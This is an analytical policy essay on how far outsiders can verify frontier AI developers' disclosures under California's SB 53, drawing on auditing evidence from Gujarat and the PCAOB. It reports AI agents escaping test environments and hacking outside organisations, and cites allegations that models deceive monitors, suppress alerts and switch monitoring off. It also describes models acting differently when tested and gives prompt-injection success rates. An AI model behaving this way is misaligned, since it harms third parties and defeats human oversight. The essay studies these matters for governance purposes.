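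An outsider who buys access to a model tests it with its safeguards on. If it refuses her question about a dangerous pathogen, she learns something about the safeguards but very little about what the underlying model can do. She could get the same refusal even if the developer's claim that the underlying model offers no significant help with weapons were badly wrong. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without these safeguards and access to the model's raw reasoning, neither of which ordinary customers get.

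The riskiest version of a model may also not be on general sale. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that OpenAI limited the model to approved security customers. Restricting access is probably sensible, but it means fewer people can contradict what OpenAI reports about the model. When a model stays inside the company, there may be no outsiders who can do so.

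Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use.

Outsiders can still learn a fair amount about safeguards, because a successful attack on a product is direct evidence against a claim that it resists attack. The security company Gray Swan publishes a tracker of tests that attack AI models, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In one test, attackers hide malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attacks, they compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. If Nvidia had claimed that its model was robust against these attacks, an outsider could cite the second figure to dispute the claim.

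Google's low figure is reassuring but less conclusive, since a sixteenth attack might work. Testers can disprove a claim that nobody can break a safeguard by breaking it once, but they can't prove the claim however many of their attacks fail. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

Low cheating rates on the tracker can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8 per cent. That may mean OpenAI has largely fixed the cheating METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol, although the models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison. METR warned in June that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers don't get in a conventional evaluation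 before release.

### Weight security

Eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how they protect their model weights. Wan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study, which found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would secure their weights had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Part of the difference arose because the index prompted some companies to disclose their measures for the first time.

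The public would learn that a developer's security measures had failed if the model weights appeared online or a thief claimed to have them. If the thief kept quiet, even the developer might not notice, because copying a file leaves the original in place. An expert with permission can look for weaknesses by trying to break in, but her failure wouldn't show that a foreign intelligence service would fail too.

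### Work inside the company

California's quarterly summaries concern internal use, where outsiders see least. SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary should contain beyond the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller list, covering what internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. The proposal also covers publicly available models if the company uses them for sensitive work such as AI research or writing training data. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties.

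They would start with four questions, which they think would be useful without burdening companies much:

- What worrying behaviour does the developer watch for, and what would it do if it saw some?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

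The answer to the fourth question is probably the easiest to verify with access. Software companies usually record who approved each change, so an inspector could count the approvals and compare the share of approved changes with the reported figure. She still couldn't tell whether the expert had read a change or just clicked a button. To check the answer to the second question, she would need access to the internal models, and her result would depend on how she tested them.

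Charnock and colleagues concede that reports like these are hard to verify, and that a developer could understate its risks if nobody could check. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks create a written record that regulators could use if a claim proved false. This seems too optimistic, because a written record makes lying riskier only if someone later obtains evidence of the lie, and most of the evidence about internal use stays inside the company. Charnock and colleagues themselves list several things a developer might want to hide, including weak safeguards and models that work for long periods with little supervision.

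Access to a developer's systems can help outsiders check its disclosures. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Four large developers have since let METR assess their most capable internal models. Each of these exercises depended on the company's consent.

Some internal facts are recorded only by the company itself. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had rated the work.

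No law required the figure, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it with that caveat. But outsiders have nothing to compare it with, because nobody outside Anthropic records whether Claude led the work or assisted. A rating model that overstated Claude's role would inflate the 26 per cent without anyone lying, and one that understated it would make the figure too low. If the ratings used the same model and standard throughout, the growth since February may be more reliable than the level. An auditor with access to the records could ask people to rate a sample of the tasks again, though the raters would first have to agree on what counts as leading a task.

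### Incidents

When an incident harms someone outside the company, the victim is an outside witness and may know about it before the company does. For example, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in in July 2026, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An incident with no outside victim, such as a model deceiving its developer, may appear only in the company's logs. An inspector could search those logs for events that the company noticed and failed to report, but neither the inspector nor the company can find an event that the monitoring never recorded.

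The table brings the eight disclosures together. Its last column lists what nobody currently knows how to establish, even with the developer's full cooperation.

| Disclosure | Public evidence | Evidence available with access | No known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of a framework | The developer's website; saved copies of earlier versions | The unredacted text | None needed |
| Adherence to the framework | A missing report; a release that breaks a specific promise | Test logs, records of release decisions, interviews | Showing a breach of a promise too vague to break |
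| Training compute | Estimates from chips, dates and model size | Training logs; bills from the owner of the chips | Reading an exact figure off the finished model |
| Capability scores | Repeat tests on the released product | Tests on the original version without safeguards; full records of the developer's tests | Finding the most a model could do with the best possible set-up |
| Safeguard tests | Successful attacks on the product | Attacks by people who know how the safeguards work; the developer's own results | Proving that no attack would succeed |
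| Security of model weights | Leaked weights; a theft that becomes public | Attempted break-ins; access logs | Proving that nobody has an undetected copy |
| Internal use | Employees' statements; figures the developer volunteers | Usage logs, approvals of changes, the internal models | Proving that a model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Incidents | Reports by outside victims | Monitoring logs; records of internal investigations | Finding events that left no trace |

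The middle column would be the most useful to a regulator, but SB 53 gives California no right to anything in it. More access or larger fines wouldn't make the entries in the last column checkable, because that requires better science.

### Laws that ask for what nobody can check

Shen and colleagues advise legislatures not to require unverifiable disclosures without also creating the means to verify them. They base this on a study of training data laws, in which they identify three fallacies, each a gap between what a disclosure law promises and what it does.

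A disclosure law has a specification gap when the information it requires can't serve the law's purpose. California's AB 2013 requires only a general summary of training data, including whether the data contain copyrighted work. A novelist who wants to know whether a model learned from her book needs an answer about that book. She could try to make the model recite it, but the result could mislead her, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it and can also produce, word for word, a passage that wasn't in its training data.

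Shen and colleagues also describe an enforcement gap, which they illustrate with the food labels that inspired much of the campaign for AI transparency. Random sampling has ended, and the two agencies responsible work under half a dozen statutes and define some claims differently. Consumers can't sue over a false label under federal law, and lawsuits under state law are expensive and have done little to improve accuracy overall. In practice, the government has left labelling to the food companies.

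AI regulators can't measure a model's training data the way a food inspector can measure vitamins. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it, and the most likely penalty is up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits using copyrighted books may be sued by their authors for far more, so by the truth-telling condition it might do better to disclose too little and risk the fine.

The last is an impact gap, when even accurate information changes nothing. A customer who dislikes how one company gathered its data may find that every good model was trained on the same scraped web pages. Firms can also respond in unintended ways. After the United States required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to get into trouble for over-reporting than for under-reporting. A frontier developer could similarly list every conceivable risk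 in its framework, which would protect it from a charge of omission but give readers almost no useful information.

A legislature that followed Shen and colleagues' advice could still cover some of the subjects in the table's last column by asking for related facts that can be checked. For example, a developer can't prove that its safeguards will hold, but it can report who attacked them, for how long and how often the attacks succeeded, and an inspector could compare that report with the logs.

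### When the developer is wrong

So far the problem has mostly been that outsiders can't see what the developer knows, but sometimes the developer doesn't know either. OpenAI's staff were puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8 per cent) and GPT-5.5 (0.4 per cent) on ARC-AGI-3, since GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics. They traced much of the shortfall to the Standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing those two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

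OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate the low score, which made its model look weak. If the test had measured help with a cyberattack, a low score would have been welcome, and the company would have had much less reason to check whether the set-up was understating the model's ability. It could have filed, in good faith, a result that was wrong by a factor of three.

Even a penalty that deterred every lie wouldn't correct this kind of error. SB 53 gives developers some reason to be careful, since its good-faith exception protects only statements that were also reasonable. But a developer can use the best method available and still miss something that a better one would find a year later. Charnock and colleagues also mention a concern that companies forced to publish findings about their internal practices might avoid looking at them too closely.

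An investigator can catch a lie by finding evidence, such as an email, of what the developer's staff knew. Catching an honest error requires testing the model again, preferably in a different way. If two testers each miss 10 per cent of dangers and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent. If both use a test harness that discards the model's reasoning, they will probably miss the same dangers, and the second test will add very little.

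## How frontier AI disclosure duties have been enforced so far

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect. The suit is about AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers, and its caption cites unfair competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. Two months earlier, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog with no power to demand documents, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

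### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke California's SB 53 at least three times in 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document in which SB 53 requires it to explain how it manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, it would place the model in one of three risk tiers, each with its own precautions.

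OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gives a tier for any of the four dangers.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under a different internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices match particular legal requirements.

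This defence is fair for cyber risk, because someone who reads that Astra is at the top of one scale loses little by not seeing its place on another. It is much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. If that is right, OpenAI published no rating for the danger that its agents had demonstrated in July.

The system cards can't show whether OpenAI assigned the tiers without publishing them or never assigned them. If it assigned them, it may have followed its framework, but it would have to explain why it left the results out of reports that must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. If it never assigned them, it probably broke the framework. Anyone can allege one breach or the other from documents on OpenAI's website, but the state would need internal records to learn which one happened.

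The Midas Project checked for consistency between two things that OpenAI had written. This falls short of verification, but it needed no inside access and took little more than the time to read four documents. The check was possible only because OpenAI had made a precise promise.

An earlier dispute involved less precise wording. In February, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in the Preparedness Framework, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. A developer writes its own framework, is the first to interpret it, and can change it as long as it discloses major changes within 30 days.

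If the state won the maximum penalty for all three later releases, OpenAI would pay $3 million. Other developers could avoid similar penalties by promising less.

### How the incidents came to light

OpenAI dates the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to 11–13 July 2026. About 700 agents running on OpenAI's experimental models allegedly took part. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and made that public the next day. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

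The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before, that its agents had left their testing environment. If an official had asked on 14 July whether any agents were out of control, OpenAI might have sincerely answered "no" because it had missed the signs. The same answer would have been careless or worse if staff had seen the signs and ignored them, and the official would have had no way to tell which was the case.

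Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Google confirmed an incident only after the press reported it. California's complaint against OpenAI also covers non-public data that the company's models allegedly took from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

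| Incident | Who detected it | When the developer knew | When an authority could have known | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Days later, when Hugging Face told OpenAI; OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role, both from public announcements | No, according to the state |
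| Australian government websites, June | Unclear | Unclear | By 16 November, when California sued | Only if it met the test for deception |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models, from April | Unclear | By 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic's announcement | Only if it met the test for deception |
| OpenAI's own infrastructure, date not public | Unclear | Unclear | By 16 November | Only if it met the test for deception |
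| More than 80 losses of control during OpenAI's tests (includes some of the above) | OpenAI, at least in part | Unclear | When OpenAI told the Attorney General, by 16 November | Depends on the incident |

The third column has the most serious gaps, because SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and the act doesn't define "discover". Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for companies' chief lawyers, advises them to choose their own definition.

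If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable, OpenAI could have argued that it discovered the incident on 20 July and so had until 4 August to report it. A prosecutor might have replied that the reporting period began when Hugging Face called, or when OpenAI's staff first saw evidence that agents had escaped. In the last case, the deadline could have passed before the attack was over.

OpenAI went public one day after tracing the attack, much faster than SB 53 would have required. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and had good reason to look for the culprit, so we can't tell from this case how quickly OpenAI would have disclosed an incident that no outsider had noticed.

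The Wall Street Journal reported in early October that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. According to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, New York City Council members asked Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, about the report. She said that she had played no part in the decision and didn't know if that was the reason for the firings, and that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation.

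### What California was entitled to hear

California said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the act's definition of a reportable incident clearly didn't apply. The attack apparently hurt nobody, so it didn't count as a loss of control, and it would have counted as a catastrophe only if it had done more than $1 billion in damage.

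The remaining possible ground for reporting is deception, which a developer may have to report even if nobody is hurt. But an agent that escapes a test unnoticed has not necessarily deceived anyone, so the state's view of the Hugging Face attack is defensible.

But Bonta's later allegations make it harder to believe that none of OpenAI's incidents met this test. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his allegation that the company's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He also points out that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If the state can prove such deception and show that it raised the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI may have owed the Office of Emergency Services a report.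 But the developer is the first to judge whether an event must be reported, and the office may never learn of one that the developer decides not to report.

The public can't tell how many incident reports the office has received, if any, until it publishes its first annual report in 2027. According to Mondaq, the office had no official reporting system in early 2026, only contact details for developers to use in the meantime. It has since opened the secure portal.

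*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The act does much more to trust companies than to empower verification. The report concludes that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which should help with the expertise that verification requires, but not with legal access.

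California's Governor Newsom has reached a similar view of the reporting threshold. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, cited AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked state agencies how to extend incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". On 27 October, members of the State Assembly questioned company executives about what SB 53 had achieved. Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026) reports that the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a comprehensive package of bills for the next session.

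The state's recommendations followed on 18 November. They would widen the range of incidents that developers must report and cut the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The legislature would have to enact most of these changes.

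A wider definition of a reportable incident would have covered the Hugging Face attack. A shorter deadline would have made less difference because, according to OpenAI, its monitoring had not caught the agents, and a company can't meet a 48-hour deadline for reporting something it hasn't noticed. Protection for former employees may do more to reveal incidents that a company noticed but chose not to report.

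### From investigation to lawsuit

By September, California Attorney General Bonta had announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and that month he said his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. At the end of September, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

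The Attorney General could demand evidence that the Office of Emergency Services could not, but only after an attack had given him something to investigate. He alleges in his complaint that, about seven weeks after the September subpoena, OpenAI had provided "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected security incidents. He also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

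Bonta also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". As IBTimes UK points out, the figure came from OpenAI and doesn't mean that its agents carried out 80 cyberattacks. An agent that briefly left its test environment and one that broke into another company might each count as one incident.

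OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

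The two accounts are at least partly compatible. A company can publish a long report on its worst incident and still withhold details of the other 79. It may also have good reasons to redact some details, since explaining how an agent escaped could help somebody else's agent do the same. Unlike the public, a judge can read the unredacted documents and decide whether the redactions are justified.

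In the suit, the state alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also argues that the testing was a public nuisance because it exposed large numbers of people to harm. No court has ruled on either claim.

The complaint's caption and opening paragraphs don't mention SB 53. The state could still use a breach of the act to support its first claim, which is under the Unfair Competition Law, because that law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. But the state has plausible reasons to rely mainly on older law. It had already said that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack, so it could hardly sue the company for not reporting it. SB 53 also excuses false statements that were reasonable and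 made in good faith, and it concerns only catastrophic risk, while the older law can apply to misleading promises about ordinary security.

The older law's fines are small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it names two OpenAI companies. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. A court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests models, and either could cost far more than the fines. In the truth-telling condition, these belong with the other losses, S, more than with the fine, F.

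The suit may also affect how much other developers admit. OpenAI counted its own losses of control, and the state, which could hardly have ignored the number, put it in the introduction to its complaint. A developer that looks carefully for escaped agents will find more of them than one that hardly looks, just as NASA receives more reports when pilots trust its system. A rival that reports no incidents could be safer than OpenAI or could just be looking less carefully. Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests a lower penalty for an incident that a company reports itself, but the case for leniency is weaker here because OpenAI made its admission to an office that was already investigating it.

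The European Commission can question a developer without waiting for an attack. It sent requests for information in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers began. It can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer without proving that anyone was harmed. But it would still need evidence that the answer was wrong, and a request sent only to the developer doesn't provide that evidence.

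### Filings that nobody has compared with anything

None of these cases involves a proven false filing. That is what we would expect if every developer had filed honestly, but it is also what we would expect if nobody had checked. The number of false filings that come to light is roughly

false filings × detection probability

Suppose developers send 40 confidential summaries in a year. If all are accurate, none will be exposed as false. If ten are false and each has a 1 per cent chance of being detected, there is still about a 90 per cent chance that none will be exposed. We can therefore infer very little about the summaries' accuracy from the lack of cases without some idea of the chance of detection, which is probably very low for confidential reports that the state can't check.

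The known incidents are also an unusual sample. Hugging Face could examine its own systems and had its own reasons to complain, but the public might not know about the alleged compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure if the company or the state had kept quiet. The figure of 80 gives some idea of how many incidents there may be beyond the few that outsiders can describe, but it comes from one company, which chose what to count. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has said the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and has asked anyone with relevant information to get in touch. The state is looking for the kind of witness who exposed many of the corporate frauds in Dyck and colleagues' study.

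The investigation could give California an unusual opportunity to compare what OpenAI told the state before the attack with what its staff knew at the time. OpenAI should have filed at least one summary of internal-use risk before its agents reached Hugging Face, unless it had made no assessment or had chosen a longer schedule. To make the comparison, the Attorney General would need to obtain OpenAI's test logs and internal messages through the lawsuit, and the law would have to let his office see the summaries.

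## Auditors and state evaluators as a source of verification

California's Attorney General is seeking OpenAI's internal records through a subpoena and a lawsuit, after the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor could read similar records every year without waiting for an attack, and Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor starting in 2028. Whether this makes their filings more accurate depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor and whether anyone checks the audits. The best evidence on both points comes from factories in western India.

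### Auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, created a system of yearly environmental audits because official inspections seemed to be failing to keep factories within pollution limits. Each plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and sent a report to the state's pollution board. Among other safeguards, the court barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the board decertify auditors who filed false reports.

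*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that before the experiment, the board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that this system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but taking and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently selling reports without doing all the measurements. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Plants then went to court, unsuccessfully, to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the board was ignoring them.

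The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, about half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900, which covered the work and left a small profit;
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, arriving unannounced and measuring the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks;
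- in the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned up to 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of these plants so that Duflo and colleagues could compare auditors under the old and new rules.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of the audits reported a reading as within the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, probably because a plant that looked very clean would have attracted more attention. The new rules cut the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work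 under the two sets, so it did not come from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

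The new rules made audit reports in Gujarat more accurate and plants cleaner, but they did not noticeably change the share of plants that submitted reports. In the first year, 70 per cent of plants under the new rules submitted an audit, compared with 74 per cent of the others. In the second year the figures were 70 and 64 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant. Some plants failed to file even though the law allowed the board to close them for it.

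Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat measurements would let an auditor keep the extra money and still sell a favourable report. Repeat measurements would achieve less if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would bring in work. Assigning auditors at random wouldn't be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling. Some non-randomized evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had its own effect.

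Under the new rules, auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly just for the day, much as American cities had cleaner air when they knew the monitors were on. The study also lasted only two years, which gave auditors and plants little time to find ways around the new system. The results did interest the regulator. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported this one, reports that the board is changing its rules to make audits independent.

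### More inspections, little extra compliance

During the audit experiment, the same researchers and the board also tested a simpler measure, sending more state inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that they doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the board to choose the plants for the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

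Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspections, which were assigned at random, went to the wrong plants. When officials choose, half of the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expect to be dirtiest may get ten. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators. Using a model fitted to the experiment, they estimate that inspections chosen by officials reduce pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random. But they also found that officials had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

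This is compatible with the success of random checks in the audit experiment because the two kinds of check had different targets. An extra inspection affects mainly the plant that receives it, and if the plant is only a little over the limit, the board is unlikely to impose a serious penalty. In the truth-telling condition, the visit raises the chance of detection, p, where the penalty, F, is small. A repeat measurement tests the auditor. She can't tell which of her readings the colleges will repeat, so she has a reason to take care with all of them, and the board gets better information about every plant she visits.

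Officials still need some random inspections, because otherwise they can't estimate how many violations they are missing. But a legislature that doubles a regulator's inspections without improving its information or penalties may get very little for the money.

### Inspecting company auditors

In Gujarat's experiment, clients no longer chose their auditors. American securities law lets clients choose, but since 2002 it has also provided for a public oversight board, the PCAOB (whose evidence standard was discussed earlier), to inspect auditors.

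The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every firm that audits a company listed in the United States, including firms abroad, but some foreign governments don't let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) uses this obstacle to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of earnings manipulation.

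The two sets of auditors did not observably differ before the inspections began, so the later gap probably isn't just a difference between countries. The gap also appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because governments did not choose at random whether to admit the inspectors. Auditors might also issue more warnings to protect themselves, without understanding their clients any better. Still, inspection seems to improve audits even when clients still choose and pay their auditors, which makes it a useful second best where a legislature won't accept random assignment of auditors to clients.

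### Four levels of AI audit

An AI auditor also needs to see enough to form an opinion. In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence a reader should have in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could catch | What she would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of a model, with some safeguards off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
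| 2, moderate | Months; some access to the inside of key models; samples of logs; records of decisions; staff interviews | Carelessness; gaps between policy and practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside her sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to every model, with authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; material misstatements | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
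| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; inspections at short notice; tests of the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they said level 1 was achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, and they estimate that these would cost several million dollars a year. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if companies and governments soon invested heavily in the necessary tools.

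How well an auditor could check the earlier example, "We tested the model for help with biological weapons and found no significant uplift," depends on the level of the audit. At level 1, she could question the model herself with the safeguards off, which California's Office of Emergency Services cannot do, but she would mostly accept what the company told her about its own tests. At level 2, she could repeat some of those tests and look through samples of the logs for results the company left out. If the company had run five tests and published four, she would have a reasonable chance of finding the fifth.

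Even at level 2, an auditor would assume that the company wasn't actively deceiving her. The audits available soonest are therefore better at catching carelessness and honest mistakes than determined lies. They are still worth having, since fines can't prevent honest mistakes. But a legislature that wants to catch lying developers should not expect much from a level 1 audit.

Many of the paper's contributors work at organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if governments made audits compulsory. The contributors also know better than most what an assessment involves, and they are fairly open about what the cheaper levels would miss.

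### Secrets and scarce auditors

Developers can reasonably object that giving auditors deep access endangers trade secrets and the model itself, because a thief could also reach them through an auditor's laptop. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. They also point to the "clean rooms" that companies use in merger negotiations, in which a small team reads confidential documents but stays out of commercial decisions. An auditor who breached confidentiality could face a lawsuit and lose her accreditation.

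Engineers are also developing technical protections. In one trial, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute ran evaluations inside secure enclaves, areas of a chip that protect both sides' information. So far they have done this only with small systems that Anthropic doesn't offer to customers. The auditor's tests need to be protected as well as the developer's information, because a developer that could see the tests could prepare its next model for them.

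These precautions don't remove the risk, but companies already accept a similar risk when they let outsiders examine their finances or try to break into their networks. The need for secrecy is a better reason to keep the full audit report confidential than to have no audit.

The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Many experts on frontier models own shares in a frontier company or used to work at one. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with shares in a company from leading its audit, but would let her help on a narrow technical question if she disclosed them. They also note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence when it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. A firm whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below 15 per cent and at least 11 to stay below 10 per cent:

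1 ÷ 7 = 14.3%  1 ÷ 11 = 9.1%

There may be fewer than 11 large frontier developers, too few for even one firm that audits only them to meet the limit, let alone several competing firms. Accountants and network security testing companies could meet it more easily because most of their income comes from elsewhere, but few of their staff know how to test a frontier model. A firm could combine financial independence with expertise by hiring specialists for parts of an audit, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, with the lead auditor responsible for the whole audit.

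A small market also makes it harder to copy the Gujarat experiment. In its first year, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the study, so the researchers had many to choose from when they assigned auditors. A state with three qualified AI auditors could still assign them at random, but the developer could guess fairly well which one it would get. If one of them had recently worked for the developer or a close rival, the state might have only two to choose from.

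### What Illinois requires

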